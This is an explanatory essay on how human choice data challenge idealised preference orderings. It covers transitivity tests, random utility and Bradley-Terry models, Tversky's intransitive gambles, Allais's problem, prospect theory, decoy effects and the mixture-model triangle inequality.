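# How human choice data challenge idealised theories of preference

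## What an ideal preference ordering is and how choices measure it

Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers usually describe what a person wants as a single ranking of options from best to worst. People in experiments often choose in ways that fit no such ranking. In the simplest case, a person choosing between two options at a time picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives an everyday example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), in which x, y and z are cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, so they take the cup with less sugar to keep their intake down. They can taste a difference of two lumps, and because they have a sweet tooth, they take three lumps over one.

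This is awkward for theories of preference, which explain choices by supposing that people take the best option they can get, because none of the three cups is best. A machine that serves the drinker has the same problem. If it has a record of the three choices and must pour one cup, whichever it pours will be one the drinker has already turned down for another that the machine could have poured.

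### The ranking and its axioms

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce preferences through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options the person gives one of three answers: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard them as equally desirable. The answers record order only, so "slightly better" and "far better" count the same. Write x ≿ y when the person regards x as at least as desirable as y. A preference ordering is a record of this kind that meets two conditions:

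- Completeness: for any x and y, either x ≿ y or y ≿ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems, because it permits the answer "equally desirable" but not "I cannot compare them." Someone who knows which of five objects they like best has no need to rank the other four, and may never have done so. Further thought would fill some of these gaps, but others may remain however long the person thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

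Transitivity looks more natural, and people who notice that they have violated it tend to be embarrassed and revise their answers. But people violate it easily. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions, covering every pair from nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price. Of the roughly 1,300 responses they had by April 2018, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity. The typical response was still much closer to a ranking than to random answers. Nine packages make 84 sets of three, and the median respondent violated transitivity in 6 of them, whereas someone who picked at random among the three permitted answers to each question would violate it in about 44.

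A quarter of the respondents gave inconsistent answers about the same three packages, two of which were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone called those two equally desirable, but many compared them differently with the third. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this to the order of listing. They may well be right, but a respondent who wavered between Paris and the third package could also have answered differently the second time even if the wording had been identical. Each respondent compared each pair only once, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

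The remaining axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding or removing a third option not change the preference between the first two. Anyone who always takes the best available option from one fixed ranking satisfies it, since an option that ranks at least as high as everything on a menu still does so when other options are removed. Breaking the axiom is not always foolish. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna politely refuses the last apple in the basket, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. One can preserve the axiom by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there is other fruit" as different options, but without some limit on such redescription, any choices would satisfy it. Gustafsson makes the same point about cycles, which also disappear if one describes the options finely enough.

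### From a ranking to numbers

If preferences over finitely many options are complete and transitive, an economist can represent them with a utility function, which gives each option a number such that x ≿ y exactly when x's number is at least as high as y's. The economist assigns 1 to the lowest-ranked option (or options, if several tie), 2 to the lowest of those that remain, and so on until every option has a number.

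This could fail only if at some stage no option were lowest. Osborne and Rubinstein prove by induction that this never happens. Suppose a set has a lowest option x, and add another option y. By completeness, either y is at least as desirable as x, in which case x is still lowest, or x is better than y. If x is better, everything else in the set is at least as desirable as x and so, by transitivity, at least as desirable as y, which makes y the new lowest. They illustrate the numbering with a cinema that has 40 rows of 50 seats and a filmgoer who wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, far to the left. The seat at the right-hand end of the front row gets 1, its neighbour gets 2, and the seat at the left-hand end of the back row gets 2,000. These numbers represent only the order. Doubling or squaring them all would give an equally good utility function, so they don't show that the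 best seat is 2,000 times as good as the worst.

The coffee drinker prefers each cup to one of the others, so no cup is lowest and the construction fails at the first step. No other construction would work either, because the numbers would have to satisfy u(x) > u(y), u(y) > u(z) and u(z) > u(x), which would make u(x) greater than itself.

The drinker prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, but this does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the drinker. The best-known argument that something is wrong is the money pump. The drinker starts with x, and a trader offers z for x, then y for z, then x for y plus a cent. The drinker prefers what is offered each time, and prefers x to y by enough to pay the cent, so they accept all three trades and end up paying for the cup they began with. The main weakness of the argument is that a drinker who knows the whole sequence in advance can avoid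 the loss. They foresee that taking y would lead them to pay for x, so they stop at z, which they prefer to x and got for free. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the standard version and replies with another, in which the trader asks for the money upfront. The drinker again holds x and is first offered the chance to pay a cent to keep it. If they decline, they may swap x for y, and if they decline that too, they may swap x for z. Accepting any offer ends the trading. Reasoning backwards, the drinker sees that they would take z at the last offer, and so would take y at the second, because they prefer y to z. They therefore pay the cent at the first offer, because they prefer x less a cent to y, although they could have kept x for nothing by refusing all three offers.

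### Reading preferences off choices

So far we have assumed that we know a person's ranking, but an observer normally sees only what the person chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and defining preferences by choices. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

Osborne and Rubinstein describe a rational chooser as someone who has a preference relation, knows which options are available, and picks one that is best among them. The weak axiom of revealed preference tests whether a person's choices could have come from such a relation. It requires that a person who chooses x from a menu containing y never chooses y and rejects x from any menu containing both. For finitely many options, a theorem in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states that a person's choices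 from all possible menus fit some preference relation if and only if those choices satisfy the axiom. The relation can then be recovered from choices between pairs, because x is at least as desirable as y if the person is willing to choose x when x and y are the only options.

The coffee drinker fails the test whichever cup they take when offered all three. If they take x, they fail because they reject x in favour of z when offered only those two. The same problem arises if they take y or z.

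Samuelson's proposal was very influential, but most economists never equated preferences with choices. One reason is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Two students may want the same kind of life but pick different courses because they expect different things from them. Another reason is that people have preferences about matters they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery. Osborne and Rubinstein treat preferences as a mental attitude that exists independently of any choice. If preferences simply are patterns of choice, then the drinker's preferences are cyclic and there is nothing further to ask. If choices are only evidence of preferences, the drinker may have a consistent ranking and have made a mistake in one of the three comparisons.

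### When the same question gets different answers

The obvious way to check whether a choice was a slip is to offer it again, but people often choose differently when they face the same pair repeatedly. Their attention may lapse, their appetite may change, or they may care so little about the difference that they guess. Suppose the drinker is offered x and y twenty times and chooses x fourteen times. Transitivity is defined for yes-or-no preferences, so it can't be applied directly to these mixed choices.

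Asking each question only once does not solve this problem. Someone who guesses on each of the three pairs can produce eight patterns of answers, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so a guesser looks transitive three times out of four. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 are rankings, so a guesser passes less than 12% of the time. One set of three answers therefore does not show whether a person has a ranking or cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, credit the psychologist Duncan Luce with stating the general problem: before data can test an axiom of this kind, researchers must restate it as a claim about probabilities and find statistics suited to that claim. The axiom can be restated in more than one way, and the choice matters.

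Most of the data come from forced choice, a task in which the person must pick one of two options and cannot answer "neither" or "equal". This keeps the arithmetic simple, because the probability of choosing x over y and the probability of choosing y over x must add up to 1. It also makes preferences look complete, because a person who finds two options equal, or cannot compare them, still has to pick one, and that pick looks the same as a preference. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that testing forced-choice data for rankings therefore means testing for strict rankings, which have no ties. Five options have 120 strict rankings, compared with 541 rankings if ties are allowed. A person's preferences can therefore be transitive even if the data fail this test.

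The most common restatement is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Amos Tversky used it in 1969 in his experiments on cycles. Testing it means taking a person's majority choice on each pair as their preference and checking whether these preferences form a ranking, so choosing x 51% of the time counts the same as choosing it 99% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also depends on the size of the majorities. Under the same two conditions, the person must choose x over z at least as often as they choose x over y or y over z, whichever is more frequent. If the drinker takes x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, the weak form requires at least 50% for x over z and the strong form at least 80%.

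Regenwetter and colleagues recommend giving up weak stochastic transitivity as a model of one person's transitive preferences, because someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still violate it. Suppose a drinker has three equally common moods and ranks the cups x, y, z in the first; y, z, x in the second; and z, x, y in the third. They will choose x over y two thirds of the time, y over z two thirds of the time, and z over x two thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. (Condorcet's paradox of voting has the same arithmetic, with voters in place of moods.) A violation can therefore mean that preferences are cyclic, or only that they change.

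Random utility models allow for such changes. Each option's utility varies randomly, and the person picks whichever option has the highest utility at that moment. In the most general form, the utilities may depend on each other in any way, provided that ties have probability zero. Forced-choice probabilities then fit a random utility model exactly when they fit some probability distribution over strict rankings, a result that Regenwetter and colleagues credit to Block and Marschak (1960). The choices of the drinker with three moods fit such a model. The model can be tested because it implies limits, known as triangle inequalities, that some sets of probabilities violate.

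### The Bradley-Terry model

Applied work mostly uses a much narrower kind of random utility model, in which each option has one fixed score and chance adds noise to it. If the noise is independent across options and follows a standard form called the extreme-value distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(x over y) = exp(u_x) / (exp(u_x) + exp(u_y))

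Here u_x and u_y are the scores, and exp(u) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The formula does not include the other options on offer, so it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

If x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The chance of choosing x over y is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The chance of choosing y over z is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), which is also 0.73 because the scores again differ by 1. The chance of choosing x over z is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88.

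The formula gives a probability above one half exactly when the first score is higher than the second. A cycle of majority choices would need u_x > u_y, u_y > u_z and u_z > u_x, the same contradiction that ruled out a utility function for the coffee drinker. So no set of scores reproduces the drinker with three moods, even though that drinker has a ranking at every moment. The model also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, since the gap between x and z is at least as large as either of the two gaps that make it up. It further requires the odds of x over z to equal the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z. Those are both 2.72 to 1, so x must be chosen over z at odds of 7.39 to 1, or 88% of the time. A person who chose x over z 80% of the time would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but not fit the model. The formula is widely used despite these strong assumptions, including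 to train reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs.

Researchers disagree about what it means when people's choices do not fit a single ranking. Some hold that people depart from a ranking in predictable directions, which a theory can describe and perhaps correct for. Others hold that people have rankings, but their choices vary because the ranking changes between occasions or because they sometimes make mistakes in acting on it. Still others hold that people often have no ranking of the options until someone asks and form a preference while answering, so how they are asked partly determines what they prefer.

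## The view that people break the ordering in predictable ways

Those who think that choice needs a different theory point to experiments in which people's choices depart from a ranking mostly in one direction, and in which the experimenters chose the options to produce those departures. If the departures came only from guessing or lost concentration, cycles would run in one direction about as often as in the other, and nobody could predict which options would cause them.

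### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce preference cycles. He built five gambles, each of which pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

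Participants saw each prize as a number but the chance of winning it only as the black part of a disc, so prizes were easy to compare but a difference of 1/24 between chances was hard to notice. Tversky therefore expected some people to use a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. People using this rule choose the gamble with the better chance if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise choose the one with the larger prize.

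Suppose a person's threshold is 2/24. The rule then works as follows:

- Between a and b, the chances differ by 1/24. This is below the threshold, so the person takes the larger prize, which is a.
- The same goes for b and c, c and d, and d and e, so the person takes b over c, c over d, and d over e.
- Between a and e, the chances differ by 4/24. This is above the threshold, so the person takes the better chance, which is e.

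The person therefore prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a. Any threshold from 1/24 up to, but not including, 4/24 gives this cycle. Someone with a lower threshold notices every difference in chance and ranks the gambles from e down to a, while someone with a higher threshold notices none of them and ranks the gambles in the reverse order. The coffee drinker follows the same kind of rule, considering taste first and sugar intake second.

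Tversky first gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short test. He kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours on the list but chose gamble e over gamble a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose from all ten pairs four times in each session, which made 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in choices between unrelated gambles so that participants would not remember their earlier answers. After each session the experimenter picked one trial, and the participant played the gamble they had chosen on it as their only payment.

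One participant took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but took a over e only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and every violation was in the direction the semiorder predicts. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five participants at the 5% level, and rejected the semiorder for one. Another participant, interviewed afterwards, described the rule almost exactly. He said he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart.

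Tversky concluded that under the right conditions some people have intransitive preferences that momentary fluctuation cannot explain. He doubted that this made them irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort and usually leads to the option that a fuller evaluation would favour, and it failed here because he had designed the gambles to make it fail. He gave car buying as an example of how it could also fail outside the experiment. A buyer starts with a $2,089 car and agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each addition seems cheap next to the price of the car. When the price reaches $2,593, the buyer realises that they would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras.

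The eight people were selected for showing the pattern, so their choices can't be used to estimate how common it is. Tversky said he was asking only whether reliable cycles could occur. A better reason to take the rule seriously is that it predicts when cycles should become rarer. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 met the selection test on the original gambles. Only 6 met it when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, so that even neighbouring gambles differed noticeably, and 8 met it when he shrank the gaps between the prizes.

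Tversky also tested the idea by having students choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students passed a selection test like the earlier one. He used their answers to estimate how large a gap in intellectual ability each of them needed before acting on it, then created new applicants based on that gap. In the second session, 30.7% of the sets of three were intransitive. The semiorder predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting model that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%.

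### Weighing differences instead of ignoring them

Under the semiorder, people ignore the prizes whenever the chances differ enough, which makes them look careless. But someone who uses all the information can also make cyclic choices. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two options attribute by attribute, turns each difference into an advantage for one option or the other, and adds up the advantages.

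Someone choosing between two of the five gambles might give the larger prize 2.5 points for each step between them on the list. They might score the better chance as the square of the number of steps, because they put disproportionate weight on large differences in chance.

| Steps apart | Points for the larger prize | Points for the better chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | Larger prize |
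| 2 | 5 | 4 | Larger prize |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9 | Better chance |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | Better chance |

A threshold of 2/24 produces the same choices, although this person weighs both attributes every time. If points were proportional to differences for both attributes, the method would be equivalent to scoring each gamble separately and picking the one with the higher score, so no cycle could arise. Tversky proved that when options have three or more attributes, the model guarantees transitivity only if points are proportional to differences on every attribute. With two attributes, the condition is slightly looser. The same curve must convert differences into points for both attributes, apart from a change of units.

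Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, make the most thorough recent case that people do choose in one of these two ways. They fitted Tversky's data and four replications with a simplified additive difference model and a threshold model that includes some randomness. For two thirds of the participants for whom they could derive predictions, a model that produces cycles fitted well and was the best fit. The additive difference model did clearly better than the threshold model for about a fifth of all participants.

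Other researchers doubt that cyclic preferences are needed to explain the data. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that people whose rankings change over time could have produced most of the data. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people and found very few who repeated a cycle.

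The semiorder can also be tested in a way that does not depend on how one models variation in choices. A person who ignores small differences in chance in one set of gambles should ignore the same differences in another set. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, gave 136 people three sets of gambles with the same chances and prizes, so that a person's choices in two sets constrained what the semiorder allowed in the third. Only one person showed cycles in two sets that a single semiorder could explain, and that person violated another condition that all semiorders imply. This is strong evidence against the semiorder as a general account of how people choose between gambles, though some people may still use it when a display makes small differences hard to see.

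### Allais's problem

People more commonly depart from expected utility theory without violating transitivity. The theory extends the idea of a ranking to gambles by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. It depends on an axiom called independence. Under this axiom, if two gambles give the same outcome in some event, the preference between them does not depend on what that outcome is. (Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a separate axiom, about adding options to a menu.) In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which most people seem to violate independence.

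*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) used a version with moderate sums in Israeli pounds, when the median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. The structure is easiest to see if we spread the probabilities over 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
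| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

In the choice between A and B, 82% of 72 respondents took B, the sure thing. In the choice between C and D, 83% took C. Yet the two choices differ only in the last column, where A and B both pay 2,400 and C and D both pay nothing. By independence, anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C.

The algebra gives the same result. Write u for utility and let u(0) = 0. Preferring B to A means

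u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500).

Preferring C to D means

0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400).

No utility function satisfies both. Economists usually explain caution by choosing a u in which each extra pound is worth less than the one before, but the contradiction holds for any u.

Kahneman and Tversky report that 61% of respondents made both popular choices. (If the same 72 people answered both problems, the percentages above imply at least 65%, but either figure is a majority.) The choices were hypothetical. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this as a weakness, but pointed out that laboratory gambles for real money tend to have small stakes and many repetitions.

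Financial professionals show the pattern as well. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened, and the other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68%. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 that both options paid when the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% took the bet with the $75,000 prize. Both choices were made by 53% of the managers. In a similar test, 98 Stanford students bet on a football game, with one in ten paid according to a choice they had made, and 46% made the equivalent pair of choices.

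These bets also count against a rival explanation, regret theory, in which people care about how an outcome compares with what the other option would have given them. Regret theory explains Allais's problem by assuming that people treat the two gambles as separate lotteries. Here the same movement of the index settled both bets, so the money managers could not sensibly treat them as separate.

### How prospect theory accounts for the choices

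Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain choices like these. It changes expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than their total wealth. They then multiply each value by a decision weight, which depends on the outcome's probability but does not equal it.

The value function flattens out as gains or losses grow, so the difference between 100 and 200 feels larger than the difference between 1,100 and 1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202. The flattening helps explain why people avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. In the 1979 study, 80% of participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but 92% preferred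 an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

The weighting function gives small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. Certainty keeps its full weight of 1, so the step from almost certain to certain counts for a lot. In the 1992 version both functions have explicit formulas. For gains,

v(x) = x^0.88

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The value of a loss is −2.25 times its size raised to the power 0.88, and the weighting function for losses uses 0.69 instead of 0.61. These numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money.

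The 1979 version weighted the probability of each outcome separately, which gives wrong results when a gamble has many outcomes. Suppose a lottery has 100 equally likely prizes, all different and all between $99 and $100. By the formula above, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055, so the hundred weights add up to about 5.5, and the lottery comes out as worth far more than a sure $100, even though every prize is less than $100. Kahneman and Tversky had avoided this problem by limiting the theory to gambles with at most two non-zero outcomes and assuming that people discard options that are plainly worse. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, removes the problem by making the weight of a gain equal to the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight of the chance of doing better. If a gamble has no losses, its weights then add up to 1.

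To work through Allais's problem, we can set v(2,400) = 1 because only ratios of values matter. Then v(2,500) = (2,500/2,400)^0.88 = 1.037. We also need the weights w(0.33) = 0.334, w(0.34) = 0.339 and w(0.99) = 0.912.

- A is worth 0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) × 1 = 0.924.
- B is worth 1.
- C is worth 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346.
- D is worth 0.339 × 1 = 0.339.

So the theory ranks B above A and C above D, as most respondents did. In both problems, the extra 100 pounds on tickets 1 to 33 adds 0.012 to the value of the riskier gamble. The effect of ticket 34, which pays nothing in the riskier gamble and 2,400 pounds in the other, differs between the problems. It lowers the riskier gamble's value by 0.088 when it is the only ticket that prevents a certain win, but by only 0.005 when it reduces the chance of winning from 34% to 33%.

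C scores only 0.007 higher than D, yet 83% of people chose C. Cumulative prospect theory on its own predicts which option a person will take but not how often they will take it, so it cannot explain why the majority was so large. A researcher has to add a separate model of chance variation to fit repeated choices.

### Testing the pattern

The two functions together imply a pattern that goes well beyond Allais's problem. People should take risks for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid them for likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman counted how often their 25 students valued a gamble above its expected value:

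| | Chance of 10% or less | Chance of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% | 10% |
| Losses | 20% | 87% |

The whole pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students individually, so it does not come from averaging over different kinds of people. The students' answers still varied a lot, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between the cash values they gave the same gamble in successive sessions.

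Low stakes do not seem to explain the results either. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value on average.

The largest replication is *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020). The 1979 paper used 20 choices, grouped into 13 contrasts that each compared people's answers with the predictions of expected utility theory. Ruggeri and colleagues gave these choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts and having everyone answer every question. The results replicated for 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts, though some effects were weaker than in 1979.

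The results from many countries make it hard to dismiss the original answers as a quirk of Israeli students. They support prospect theory less directly, since a different theory that predicted the same answers would have passed the same test. They do show that, across these countries, we can predict which way most people will depart from expected utility theory.

### Prospect theory still ranks the options

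Prospect theory gives up independence, but its method of valuing gambles keeps transitivity. It assigns each gamble a single number, which rules out cycles. In their formal statement of the 1992 theory, Tversky and Kahneman assume that preferences are complete and transitive. For Tversky's five gambles, the 1992 formulas give 1.29 for a, 1.32 for b, 1.34 for c and 1.35 for both d and e, with e very slightly ahead. A person who followed these formulas would rank the gambles from e down to a and would never choose a over b.

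A person can therefore violate one axiom and satisfy the other. Someone who makes the popular choices in Allais's problem may still have a consistent ranking of all four gambles, such as B, A, C, D, but expected utility theory could not produce that ranking. Allais-type choices are thus not evidence of cycles, and a system that models people with one score per option could in principle accommodate them, provided it does not assume that scores are averages weighted by probability.

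Prospect theory does allow for cycles. In the 1979 version, people simplify gambles before valuing them and may ignore small differences, and Kahneman and Tversky attributed some of the 1969 cycles to this. The reference point can also move with the wording of a question, which changes what counts as a loss. But the theory has no exact rule for when or how people simplify, so it can explain a cycle afterwards more easily than it can predict one. Ranyard and colleagues point out that it would fit even less well with people who weigh differences between gambles, because it assumes that people value each gamble separately.

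### Decoys

Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails in a way that marketers have found useful. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, studied what happens when a menu of two options gains a third that is worse in every respect than one of them but not the other.

Suppose a shop sells a beer with a quality rating of 70 for $3.00 and another with a rating of 50 for $2.00. Neither is both better and cheaper than the other. If the shop adds a beer rated 60 for $3.20, nobody has much reason to buy it, because the $3.00 beer is better and cheaper. But the new beer still has a higher rating than the $2.00 one. Psychologists call the new beer a decoy, the $3.00 beer the target and the $2.00 beer the competitor. Huber and colleagues compared choices with and without a decoy in several product categories and found that adding one could make people more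 likely to choose the target. According to The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice*, this happened in every category they tested except lottery tickets.

Differences between people's rankings cannot explain the decoy effect, and neither can variation in each person's ranking, as in a random utility model. If the target is someone's favourite of the three beers at a given moment, it is also their favourite when the decoy is absent. Adding the decoy therefore cannot raise the share of people who choose the target. This condition, called regularity, holds for any mixture of rankings, within one person or across a population, as long as the menu does not alter the mixture. A decoy that raises the target's share violates it.

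The menu can alter the mixture because it can carry information. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, studied choices of beer, cars and television sets and found that seven variables explained much of the size of the effect, including how much people knew about the product, how similar the decoy seemed to the target, and how popular people thought the decoy was. If buyers take the decoy as a hint about what other people want, it may change their beliefs but not their tastes. This distinction matters little for predicting purchases, but it matters for a system that has to decide which beer the buyer would be better off with.

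The effect also depends heavily on how people learn about the options. It appears most reliably when every attribute is given as a number, as when a toaster oven is rated 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. In later experiments it typically disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or judged hotel rooms from a photograph and a price. One proposed explanation is that people can see at once that 70 is better than 60, but cannot compare two tastes or photographs as precisely, so they do not notice that the target beats the decoy.

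Tversky's cycles seem to respond to presentation in the opposite direction from decoy effects. Birnbaum and Gutierrez found the cycles slightly more often, though still rarely, when people saw the chances as pictures without numbers. A semiorder produces cycles only when some differences are small enough to overlook, whereas a decoy works only if people notice that it is inferior. Predicting either departure therefore requires knowing how the options will look to the person choosing, as well as what the options are.

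## The view that people have orderings and only their choices vary

Tversky saw majority choices that ran in cycles and inferred that some people have cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues reject this inference because a person who wants different things on different days can still have a ranking on each day. Only preferences that fit no ranking at a given moment would conflict with a preference ordering. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that psychologists have often mistaken changing preferences for incoherent ones, and that the evidence for incoherent ones is weak.

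### Two advisers

Their main example is a doctoral student called Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. Jim doubts her rationality and thinks of moving to Bob's adviser. Given the same choices, Bob's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time.

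Jim's adviser then explains that she always picks the place nearest to the room where she teaches that day.

| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Suppose a person always ranks three places, A, B and C, by distance. A is nearer than B on two days out of three, B is nearer than C on two, and C is nearer than A on two. Her ranking on any one day can't form a cycle, because the distances that day can't.

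Bob's adviser cannot be choosing by distance or by any other ranking, even one that changes between occasions. He prefers B to A 10% of the time and C to B 10% of the time, so he must prefer both A to B and B to C at least 80% of the time. If he always had a ranking, he would therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time, but he does so only 70% of the time. His preferences must form a cycle on at least 10% of occasions. Using weak stochastic transitivity to test for rankings would misclassify both advisers, since Jim's violates it and Bob's satisfies it.

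The argument assumes that the answers for every pair come from the same mix of days. If Bob had asked about A and C mostly on days when his adviser taught near C, the 70% would not be surprising. The argument also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Bob's adviser could have a fixed ranking of A, B, C and sometimes name the wrong place, but he would have to make that mistake three times as often with A and C, which are furthest apart in his ranking, as with either of the other pairs.

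Some researchers assume that each person has one fixed preference and explain variable choices as random errors. Regenwetter and colleagues think this is reasonable for people who answer almost the same way every time. It works less well for people who split their choices nearly evenly, because with an error rate close to 50%, the supposed preference explains little of what they choose. Sopher and Gigliotti fitted an error model to data on cycles in 1993 and could explain the data without cyclic preferences, but only by allowing error rates above 25%.

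### Condorcet's voting paradox

Jim's mistake is an old one in the theory of voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority rule can produce a cycle even when each voter has a ranking. If three voters ranked candidates A, B and C in the three orders that Jim's adviser uses on her three days, a cycle would appear, but only in the pair-by-pair vote counts.

Jim in effect took a majority vote across his adviser's preferences on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Tversky did the same when he treated a participant's majority choice on each pair as the preference, so a cycle in those majority choices does not show that the participant had cyclic preferences on any single occasion.

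Near-indifference makes false cycles more likely. Someone who hardly cares which of two gambles they get will choose each about half the time, and in 20 trials one will usually come out slightly ahead by luck. If this happens with all three pairs among three gambles, the majorities form a cycle about a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that some of Tversky's pairs were similar enough to make indifference plausible, and that he did not allow participants to express it.

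### The mixture model and the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues propose to replace weak stochastic transitivity with a mixture model, in which a person holds a transitive ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. Each possible ranking has some probability of being the one in force when a question comes up. The probability of choosing x over y is then the total probability of all rankings that place x above y. With three options, three of the six rankings do so:

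P(x,y) = p(xyz) + p(xzy) + p(zxy)

The model allows any probabilities for the rankings, as long as they add up to 1. It might seem that a theory this permissive could explain any choices at all. In fact it implies the triangle inequality, which must hold for every three options:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

To see why, take a single ranking, so that each of the three probabilities is 0 or 1. The left-hand side could exceed 1 only if the ranking put x above y and y above z but not x above z, which transitivity rules out. Since the left-hand side is at most 1 for every ranking, its average over rankings is also at most 1.

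For Jim's adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is at the limit. For Bob's it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over it. So the mixture model can explain a cycle of majorities only if the majorities are modest. If someone chose x over y, y over z and z over x 70% of the time each, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could produce those choices.

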